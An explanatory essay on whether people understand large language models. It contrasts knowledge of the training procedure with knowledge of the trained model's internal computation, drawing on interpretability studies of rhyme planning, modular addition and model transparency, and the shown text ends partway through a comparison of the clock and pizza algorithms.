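# Do we understand how large language models work? Knowing the training procedure and knowing the internal computation

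## What the makers of a language model know

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for", where a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and computes again, repeating this step hundreds or thousands of times for a long answer.

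Engineers write a training program, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them over a huge amount of text until the model's predictions are good. Nobody writes the rules by which the model prefers "all" to "the". The engineers know every line of the training program, but they mostly cannot say what procedure the finished model follows to get from a question to an answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares the work to growing tomatoes, because a gardener can plant the seed, water it and weed around it with no idea how the plant works.

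Still, the makers know a great deal, and it is worth seeing exactly how much.

### From text to a prediction

A good example is Open-1B, a small model that the company Gensyn released in September 2026. It is weak by current standards, but its design borrows from well-known larger models, and Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues published everything about it in *OPEN-1B* (2026).

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words mostly take one token each, while the German title of an Einstein paper that Jurafsky and Martin break up has 12 words and 27 tokens. Open-1B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. It turns each token of the input into a vector, here a list of 2,048 numbers, and passes the vectors through 24 layers in sequence. The layers follow a design called the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced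 for machine translation and which is now the standard architecture for language models. Each layer performs two operations on the vector x at each position:

h = x + Attention(Norm(x))

output = h + Feedforward(Norm(h))

"Norm" only rescales the numbers to keep them in a workable range. The plus signs matter more because they show that each layer adds something to the vector and passes on the sum. The vector therefore works like a running stream, as lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) picture it.

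Attention moves information between positions in the text. Open-1B has 16 attention heads in each layer. For each token, a head computes a vector called a "query", compares it with a "key" vector computed from each token so far, and turns the matches into shares that sum to one. It then multiplies a third vector from each token, the "value", by that token's share and adds up the results. If the shares for three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the head's output comes mostly from the first token's value. *From Cognition to Computation* (2024) compares this procedure with human attention.

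The feedforward operation works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, and Open-1B has 5,632 of them in each layer, or 135,168 in all. Each neuron in this model computes two weighted sums of the 2,048 numbers in the vector, applies a fixed nonlinear function to one of them, and multiplies the two together. It then multiplies the result by each of another 2,048 weights and adds these products to the vector. Each neuron therefore has 6,144 weights. After the last layer, one more set of weighted sums produces a score for every token in the vocabulary.

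Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training, and they then stay the same for every user and every prompt. Open-1B has 1.61 billion of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion, and the largest models have trillions. Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular text, such as the output of one neuron at one position. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes the activations but not the weights, even when it contains worked examples from which the model seems to learn.

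### How training sets the weights

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. Its objective is simple: give the token that actually comes next as high a probability as possible. That token is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data.

Suppose there are only three candidate tokens and the model gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The program turns these scores into probabilities with an operation called the softmax, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, here 11.107. Suppose also that the second token is the one that follows in the training text.

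| Candidate | Score | e to the score | Probability | Correct answer | Gradient on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.665 |
| Second token | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 1 | −0.755 |
| Third token | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

The loss measures how bad the prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, which here is −ln 0.245, or 1.41. If the first token had been correct, the loss would have been 0.41.

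The gradient in the last column is the rate at which the loss would rise if that score rose slightly. The loss is the logarithm of the total (11.107) minus the correct token's score, so its gradient with respect to any token's score is that token's probability minus its entry in the "correct answer" column. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* sums this up as "prediction minus observation". Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the second token's score should go up and the other two should go down in proportion to their probabilities. If the program could subtract the full gradient from each score directly, the second token's probability would rise from 0.245 to 0.55.

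Training changes these scores by changing the weights that produce them. If a weight multiplies an activation of 0.5 and the result is added to the second token's score, the weight's gradient is 0.5 × −0.755, or about −0.378. With a step size of 0.001, plain gradient descent raises that weight by about 0.00038. An algorithm called backpropagation carries the same calculation backwards through every layer to compute a gradient for each weight in the model.

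In a real training run, each update uses the average gradient over many tokens. For most of its training, Open-1B averaged over about 4.7 million tokens per update. It used AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent that scales each weight's step by the recent history of that weight's gradients. Over 80,957 steps and 400 billion tokens, the loss on text held out of training fell from 6.59 to 2.58. This means the typical probability the model gave to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from about 0.14 percent to 7.6 percent.

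The update rule adjusts each weight only to reduce prediction error. A weight goes up because a higher value would have made the right tokens in the current batch of text slightly more probable. The rule has no term for grammar, France or addition, so it doesn't specify what a weight will come to represent. The weight might end up helping to detect plural nouns, Python code, or several unrelated things at once.

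### The later stages

After pretraining, a model continues the text it is given, which is often not what a user wants. It may respond to a question with another question, since one question may well follow another on a web page. Stanford's *Appendix A. Guest Lecture* calls this an objective mismatch because the pretraining loss does not directly select for helpful answers and appropriate refusals, even though the model may be capable of them. Developers therefore train the model further, which they call post-training.

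Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same loss as the worked example, but the text now consists of instructions paired with good responses. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses in which someone, usually a person, has marked one as better, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model has no example answer to copy. It generates its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Post-training* (Mueller and Gao, 2026) describes this as learning by experience.

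The Allen Institute for AI and its partners documented one such sequence from end to end. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that base training of their 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days, mostly spent pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine more days. The training used up to 1,024 processors. Each stage has a written objective and adjusts the model's weights along a gradient. When the reward comes from checking whether a mathematical answer is right, it constrains the answer far more than how the model reaches it.

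### Holding the code, the data and the weights

Someone who has all three, as the staff of an AI company generally do for their own models, knows the following:

- the size of every matrix and the order of every operation;
- the text the model trained on;
- the objective and the update rule at each stage;
- the value of every weight, at the end and at each saved checkpoint along the way;
- every activation, for any input they care to try;
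- how the output changes if they alter any of these numbers and run the model again.

They may also be able to rerun the training and record each operation, but this is difficult because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. If a machine rounded every sum to a whole number, 0.4 + 0.4 + 10 would come to 11 when it added the small numbers first, and to 10 when it added them last. Processors split long sums in different ways, so their results can differ slightly. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), these differences can make a model answer the same question differently on two occasions, even with the same weights and random seed, because the server processed it alongside different requests.

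Engineers can remove the discrepancies. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the training system for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. Donaghy and colleagues went further and forced a single order of operations on every type of hardware, so that anyone can replay any step of Open-1B's training on an ordinary computer and get the same result to the last bit. This made matrix arithmetic several times slower than usual, but it lets an auditor inspect the model's history in detail and see, for example, that the run's safeguard against abnormally large gradients was triggered twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737.

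This establishes that the training followed the published recipe, with no hidden data and no tampering. It doesn't show how the finished model completes a sentence. With 1.61 billion weights and some 81,000 updates, the full record contains around 130 trillion individual weight changes. These are all correct and reproducible, but the record doesn't explain what any of them is for.

### What outsiders can see

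The public usually has much less access. Users of a closed model such as Claude or GPT can send text and read the reply, but they can't see the weights or activations. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as those in Alibaba's Qwen family, and inspect every weight and activation, but the training data and code generally stay private. A few projects publish the weights, data and code, including Olmo 3, Open-1B and the Swiss model Apertus. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) was released with its training code, its major intermediate checkpoints and all its training data.

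Such openness is rare. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. All 41 described the stages of training, and 37 met the criterion for training objectives, but only three adequately broke down their data by subject. None of the 27 open-weight releases provided the training code, though this is partly because of how the paper defines that category. Companies have also become more secretive on some points. The report on Meta's first Llama model listed its data sources and their proportions, but later Llama reports include no equivalent list.

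*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in transparency among companies, whose average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The team rewrote its criteria and added new companies that year, so part of the drop may reflect those changes. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

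People can easily confuse this secrecy with the scientific problem. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026), an independent researcher, describes a university event at which a physicist asked the audience who fully understands modern AI, and later answered that AIs are black boxes and nobody does. Henry agrees that nobody does but objects to "black box" because the phrase combines two claims. The first, that people cannot look inside, is true for customers of a closed model but not for anyone who has the weights. The second, that people have not finished making sense of what they see there, is true for everyone. Henry compares this to the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons biologists mapped completely in the 1980s and whose wiring they still argue about.

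A company could fix a lack of access by publishing its model's weights. But Open-1B shows that researchers can have full access to a model and still not understand its internal computation.

### What the record leaves out

Gyges draws the same distinction in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* The architecture, gradient descent and the objective are known, but the result of running them mostly isn't. Nobody can work out from the training code what poem the model will write, and running the model produces the poem without explaining why the model wrote it. People disagree about whether knowing the training procedure counts as understanding, but it doesn't provide a description of what the numbers in the model do, in terms a person can follow. Textbook coverage is uneven in the same way. The August 2026 edition of Jurafsky and Martin has full chapters on transformers and post-training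 and about half a chapter on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside the trained model.

Researchers who try to describe a model's internal computation use three terms. A feature is a property of the input or of the planned output that some part of the activations represents. Anthropic's researchers found one in Claude that became active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature need not correspond to a single neuron, and many researchers look for features in patterns spread across many neurons.

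A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable step of the computation. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* traces the idea to a 2020 proposal by Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI, in which features linked by weights form circuits. In a simple example, one part might find where a person's name last appeared in the text and pass that position to another part, which raises the score of the word that followed the name.

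An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation or a weight, made to see how the output changes. Anthropic's team intervened on the bridge feature by holding it at a high value while the model ran. Claude then mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge even when it was irrelevant to the question.

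## Deciding what counts as understanding

People who disagree about whether anyone understands language models often mean different things by the word. They may mean any of these:

- knowing the recipe, which is the architecture, data, objective and update rule that produced the model;
- being able to compute every step the model takes on a given text;
- knowing the mechanism, which is the procedure the model follows, described in terms of what its parts represent and do;
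- being able to predict what the model will do;
- knowing why training produced this mechanism and not another that would have worked as well.

It is quite possible to have some of these without the others, and a two-line poem is enough to show it.

### A rhyme for "grab it"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anyone who has used a chatbot could have predicted that the second line would rhyme. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which knew the training procedure, and they could compute every step the model took. They still guessed wrong about how it produced the rhyme. They expected it to write most of the line before looking for a last word that rhymed and made sense. Instead,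 they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

To check that these features mattered, the team suppressed them and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. This changed the probabilities for the last word of the line, but only when they did it at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues call this planning and could describe part of the mechanism. The sound at the end of the first line activates some candidate words, which then influence how the model composes the second. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed the rest, or the model may not always work this way.

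Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same mechanism in three open-weight model families: Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the coming rhyme word from the activations at one position. In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better at the line break than at the first word after it, so the activations at the line break carried information about the rhyme. To test whether the models used this information, they ran each model on a first line with a different rhyme, copied the activations at the line break into the original run, and checked which rhyme the second line followed.

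When they did this at layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B, 63 percent of the completions used the copied rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did at any layer. Those two models kept using the last word of the first line instead. The 63 percent is a rough figure because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between the models is large.

Nobody could have discovered this difference by reading the poems. It is also unclear why training produced the line-break mechanism in one model and not in the others. Size alone can't explain it, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model. Ma and Rui suggest that the mechanism depends on a particular combination of scale and architecture, but this describes where the mechanism appeared more than it explains why.

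Researchers who find a "plan" in a model may not know what it does. *What's the plan?* (2026) separates forward planning, in which the model forms a representation of the goal word, from backward planning, in which that representation shapes the words leading up to it. It reports evidence for both across 23 open-weight models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only forward planning when Qwen-3 models completed couplets. In that study, researchers pushed the models towards a new rhyme, kept the words the models wrote on the way to it, and then stopped pushing. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time, which suggests that the words they had kept were not leading up to the new rhyme.

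### Gears and quantum fields

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing any system that processes information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies them to neural networks. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, which for the couplet is a second line that rhymes and makes sense. The algorithmic level covers the representations and the steps, such as candidate words that become active at the line break and then guide the rest of the line. The implementation level covers how a physical machine carries out those steps, here through matrix multiplications on a processor.

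Researchers know essentially everything about the implementation level of a language model and rather little about the algorithmic level. According to *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), neuroscientists also want to understand brains at roughly the algorithmic level, although they rarely say so. They usually want a simplified account of how the system transforms information, which some of them draw as a flowchart.

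Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point with a car part in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A differential lets one shaft drive two wheels on the same axle at different speeds when a car turns a corner. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears. An answer about quantum fields might be true, and someone with enough computing power could use it to predict how the gears move, but the person who asked would be right to dismiss it. By this analogy, a full list of a model's weights and activations is like the answer about quantum fields.

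The comparison assumes that a trained network can be explained the way a differential can. An engineer designed the differential, so an explanation in terms of gears was bound to exist. Nobody has shown that an equivalent explanation exists for everything a trained network does.

Philosophers ran into a similar problem with computer simulations. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know everything about it that matters for knowing its results. He called it essentially opaque if the person could never know all of this, given the kind of creature they are. Ordinary opacity depends on the person and the time, so a process that is opaque to everyone in 2026 need not remain so. People who call language models black boxes often don't say which kind of opacity they mean.

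Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm that the whole system follows. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Open-1B, whose training anyone can replay bit for bit, has about as much run transparency as a language model can have. Its training program is also functionally transparent, because people wrote it to follow an algorithm they chose. The trained model is not functionally transparent, because nobody has identified the algorithm it follows. This also limits its structural transparency, since nobody can match the weights to the steps of an unknown algorithm.

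### "Grown more than they are built"

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that people outside the field are often surprised and alarmed to learn that AI developers do not understand their own creations, and that this concern is justified. A programmer puts in the lines that a video game character speaks, but nobody can say precisely why a language model summarising a financial document chooses one word over another. Amodei quotes the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who likes to say that such systems "are grown more than they are built". Wattenberg makes the same point with his comparison to tomatoes. Amodei adds that people understand many other things, such as snowflakes, economies and human evolution, in principle but not in detail.

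When a television interviewer objected that people had designed these systems, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly replied that people had designed only the learning algorithm. He said this was a bit like designing the principle of evolution, and that the algorithm had then produced complicated networks from data (quoted in Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement*).

The "grown, not made" metaphor explains how someone can make a thing without understanding it, but it is vague about what they fail to understand. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott has used the metaphor and has mixed feelings about it for this reason. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, he identifies two gaps in understanding. The first is which abilities to expect from a model trained to predict words, and why those abilities develop at all. The second is how the model's weights produce its behaviour.

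Trott's own comparison is more exact than the one with a plant. Suppose engineers build a machine out of cogs and levers and train it to puff out the right pattern of exhaust fumes for each input. It gets very good at this, and then they notice that it has also learned to drive. They know what they trained it to do, but not why it can drive or which cogs steer it.

A reviewer of one of Trott's papers objected that researchers already know, more or less, how transformer language models work, so there was no need to study how they use context to work out the meaning of words. The reviewer had a point about the architecture, since textbooks explain what an attention head computes. But knowing that isn't enough to determine what role a particular head plays in a particular trained model.

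### Deep Blue's numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares set a very high standard for understanding, based on Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They write that its engineers could have given the entire meaning of every number in the program and predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change its play. They say that interpretability research has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they admit that they did not calculate this figure. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that Bourgon heads. The institute expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods.

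One of their favourite results in this research came from the independent laboratory Transluce, which studied why a small Llama model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Some of the strongest activations on the word "bigger" were related to the September 11 attacks, dates in general, or Bible verses. September 11 comes after September 9, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but thought the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. He also thought that knowing something related to each of millions of activations is different from knowing everything about one of them.

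The Deep Blue standard is clear. It requires knowing the mechanism but not being able to predict the behaviour. Deep Blue's engineers could not have predicted its move in a difficult position without running it, since otherwise they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. The standard may also be stricter than most purposes need, and programmers don't always meet it for their own software.

How strict a standard should be depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi repeat a saying known as Dmitry's Koan, according to which people can interpret a neural network only at some scale of precision. A rough account may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model's behaviour a little. Someone who wants a guarantee that the model will never do a certain dangerous thing needs a far more complete account, because the danger may come from whatever the rough one leaves out. Yudkowsky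 and Soares want something close to a guarantee, so a strict standard makes sense for them. Other researchers have tried to quantify precision, for example with surprise accounting, which adds the length of an explanation to the amount it leaves unexplained.

### Is the recipe the right thing to understand?

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), DeepMind researcher Timothy Lillicrap and neuroscientist Konrad Kording accept that nobody understands trained networks, but they doubt that the mechanism is the right thing to try to understand.

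Lillicrap and Kording argue that people can only grasp a reasonably short description, so understanding a network depends on whether it can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. In Go, by contrast, nobody has found a short list of rules that captures strong play, and however many rules a player has learned, the remaining ones still matter. Ordinary knowledge is more like Go. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones in it. No principle would let anyone derive these facts. A network that performs as well as a person has to store a huge number of such facts, so it is unlikely to have a short description. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress photo-classifying networks below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not make sense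 of even the compressed versions.

The architecture, the learning rule and the objective fit into a few pages of code. Someone who knows them can build a variant for a new task, while someone who has only the weights is limited to the task the network already performs. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should shift some of their time from asking how the brain works to asking how it learns to work.

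This is a serious argument, but its first problem is that the recipe is short only if it leaves out the data. Lillicrap and Kording concede that nobody can communicate the data in any straightforward way. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether an explanation of vision would then have to include an entire collection of training photographs. Without the data, the recipe hardly describes any particular model, since the same few pages of code could produce one model that writes French and another that writes Python.

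Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 find the rhymes in couplets in different ways, although their training recipes are nearly the same at the level of a few pages of code. All three are transformers that learned to predict the next token by gradient descent. They differ in their data and in details of their design, and a complete recipe does determine the weights, since an exact rerun would reproduce them. But nobody can work out from any of these recipes whether the model will use the line break to find its rhyme.

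Even if facts can't be compressed, it also doesn't follow that procedures can't be. The facts about balloons and the list of English words that rhyme with "night" may be impossible to compress, but the procedure that looks them up could still be short. "At the line break, activate words that rhyme with the end of the last line" is one sentence, and a person can understand it without knowing all the rhymes. Similarly, the 2020 paper on vision suggests that because only certain sets of weights let a network classify photographs well, those sets may share essential properties that are shorter to describe than the weights.

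The best defense of Lillicrap and Kording is that the couplet is an easy case. A large model does millions of different things, and if each needs its own sentence, the full explanation may be about as long as the model. Gyges has the same worry and predicts that it will get worse as systems improve, because if training produces a model with nothing wasted, no explanation can be shorter than the model itself. The history of language models since 2019 also supports Lillicrap and Kording, since most of the progress has come from better recipes and more computing power, and very little from knowledge of circuits. They were careful to recommend the recipe "at least for the moment" and to allow that people might eventually understand a trained network.

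Researchers who study mechanisms have to bet that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they learn to generalise, meaning to handle cases that were not in their training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and describe it as a conjecture. A network can generalise only by learning regularities, and regularities make a thing compressible. This is a good reason to expect that some short explanations exist. It is a weaker reason to expect that they cover most of what a model does, or that a person could follow them.

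Knowing the training procedure therefore counts as understanding, and it is probably the most useful kind for building the next model. Explaining why an existing model gave a particular answer requires knowing its internal computation.

### What an explanation of a mechanism has to do

The explanation "It rhymes because it read a lot of poetry" is true of all three models that Ma and Rui compared, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a stricter definition of the explanations sought in mechanistic interpretability. Such an explanation must be about the model, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace every causal step from the input to the output, and make claims that an experiment could prove wrong.

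If an explanation must be about the model, it covers only part of a chatbot or an agent. These larger systems may also include search tools, a method for picking words from the model's probabilities, and other models working with it. A perfect account of one network might not be enough to predict what such a system will do.

The definition also rules out explanations that only match the model's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's own. For example, one could explain Llama's couplets by saying that the model stores the rhyme at the line break and reads it from there. This explanation correctly predicts that the second line will rhyme, but Ma and Rui's experiment showed that the model doesn't produce the rhyme that way.

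The same experiment shows why finding information inside a model is not enough. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, a pattern of activations represents something only if it carries the information, the model uses that information, and putting the wrong information there can make the model mistaken. A probe only tests whether the information is present. Llama-3.1-70B has the information at the line break, but replacing it makes almost no difference to the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing it often makes the model write the second line for a rhyme that isn't in the poem.

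### The claim that the problem was "resolved"

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. It later made the same claim in its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to an inquiry by the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated the claim to a US Senate forum in December 2023. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) answers the objection that the reasoning behind AI models' conclusions is not explainable by saying that recent advances by the industry "have now solved this problem", but he doesn't name any of these advances. In a statement to the same forum dated a week earlier, Bourgon wrote of AI models that "we currently have no real understanding of how they work".

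Casado argued for open-source AI on the grounds that thousands of people can inspect open code and find its flaws. Publishing a model's code and weights does let outsiders compute every step, and the firm would have been right about open models if it had claimed only that. But its claim was about the reasoning behind the models' conclusions, which is a question of mechanism, and no advance had come close to settling that question. In October 2023 Anthropic had published a prominent result using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features, but the model it studied was a small transformer with a single layer.

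Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Casado later acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. The signatories of the letter to the president included the economist Tyler Cowen, the programmer John Carmack and Yann LeCun, who was then head of AI research at Meta. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter, and that the claim was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has asked either government to correct the record.

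Some researchers thought their own field was partly to blame. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, argued that Anthropic had oversold its interpretability work and that this seemed to have contributed to Andreessen Horowitz's claim. Commenters replied that Anthropic had always said how much work remained, and that the firm alone was responsible for the error. Casper thought this was basically fair, but still expected headlines such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" to reinforce the misconception. That headline comes from a May 2024 paper, so it can't have influenced the firm in 2023, though publicity around the October 2023 paper might have.

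## What the training procedure reveals about the trained model

People who know a training procedure can predict some things about a model before they train it. The most reliable prediction is the loss. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind team trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

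loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The constants depend on the text and how it is split into tokens, but developers rely on such formulas, called scaling laws, to plan expensive training runs. OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, released in 2023, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

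The loss is an average over every token, so it doesn't reveal what a model can do. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that language models' scores on many benchmarks jumped abruptly as the models grew, while their loss fell smoothly.

The training objective can also help predict a model's mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where this ought to make no difference. One such task is decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, since the method is the same whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4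 is long out of date, but a year later the same researchers found a weaker version of this pattern in o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Their argument helps predict which messages a model is more likely to get wrong, but it doesn't explain how the model decodes any of them.

In 2024 Shai, Marzen and colleagues went further in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* and predicted a pattern in the activations themselves. They generated strings of symbols with a machine that has three hidden states. At each step the machine emits a symbol and may change state, with fixed probabilities. Someone who sees only the symbols can't be sure which state the machine is in but can calculate the probability of each state, and these three probabilities mark a point in a triangle. For this machine, the points that can occur form a fractal. The team worked out the fractal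 from the machine alone, trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol, and recovered the same fractal from the transformer's activations with a linear map.

This is probably the best example of predicting a network's internals from its training procedure. But the prediction required knowing exactly what process produced the data, and nobody can write down the process that produces human text. It also covered only what the activations represent, not how the layers compute it.

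### Addition on a circle

Even when people know everything about the data, the mechanism can surprise them. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The sum a + b mod 113 is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only 12,769 possible problems, and they trained the model on 30 percent of them and tested it on the rest.

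The network soon answered every training problem correctly but did badly on problems it had not seen, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen problems began to rise, and it reached nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before leaving for vacation.

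The trained network uses trigonometry to add the two numbers, though someone who knew only the training procedure might expect it to add them directly and subtract 113 when the total is too large.

The network gives each number a position on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits k × a / 113 turns from the start, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. At frequency 14, the number 100 sits 1,400/113 turns round, which is 12 whole turns and 44/113 of another. The number 20 sits at 54/113 of a turn. Adding the two gives 98/113, which is the position of 7, because 14 × 7 = 98. The network needs no separate step to wrap the sum at 113, because 113 steps always lead back to the start.

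A transformer has no built-in operation for adding angles, but it can multiply and add cosines and sines. If w stands for 2πk/113, school trigonometry gives:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 100 and 20 at frequency 14, the first line comes to (−0.768 × −0.990) − (0.640 × 0.138), or 0.672, which is the cosine of 98/113 of a turn. The attention heads and neurons compute both quantities approximately. The output weights then give every candidate answer c a score:

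cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. But a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some of the wrong ones, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies. If all five counted equally, the right answer, 7, would compare with the wrong answer 15 as follows:

| Frequency | Score for 7 | Score for 15 |
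|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues found this procedure by examining the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, to the weights that encode the input numbers and measured the strength of each of 56 frequencies. Only six had any real strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them. They then multiplied together the weights that carry the neurons' outputs to the final scores. Ten patterns, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the resulting matrix with an error of less than 0.55 percent.

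Each pattern picks out a weighted sum of the neurons. For the cosine at frequency 14, this sum was roughly 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), which is close to 44 times the first identity above. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

The researchers had the complete data, objective, architecture and update rule, all of which were simple and none of which specified circles. In hindsight, a circle is a natural way to represent numbers that wrap around, but the researchers still had to examine the network's internal computation to learn that it used one, and which five frequencies it used.

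### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers now call this procedure the clock, and training doesn't always produce it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One, a standard single-layer transformer, learned the clock. In the other, they held the attention constant, so the heads couldn't change how they divided attention among the tokens in response to the input. That network learned a different procedure, which they named the pizza.

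The pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 6, which also add up to 8. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so a network can find the sum by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The clock algorithm has to multiply a number computed from a by a number computed from b, which attention does well, while the pizza algorithm only needs absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily.

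The pizza has a weakness when the two numbers sit opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. This shows up in the formula for the score:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

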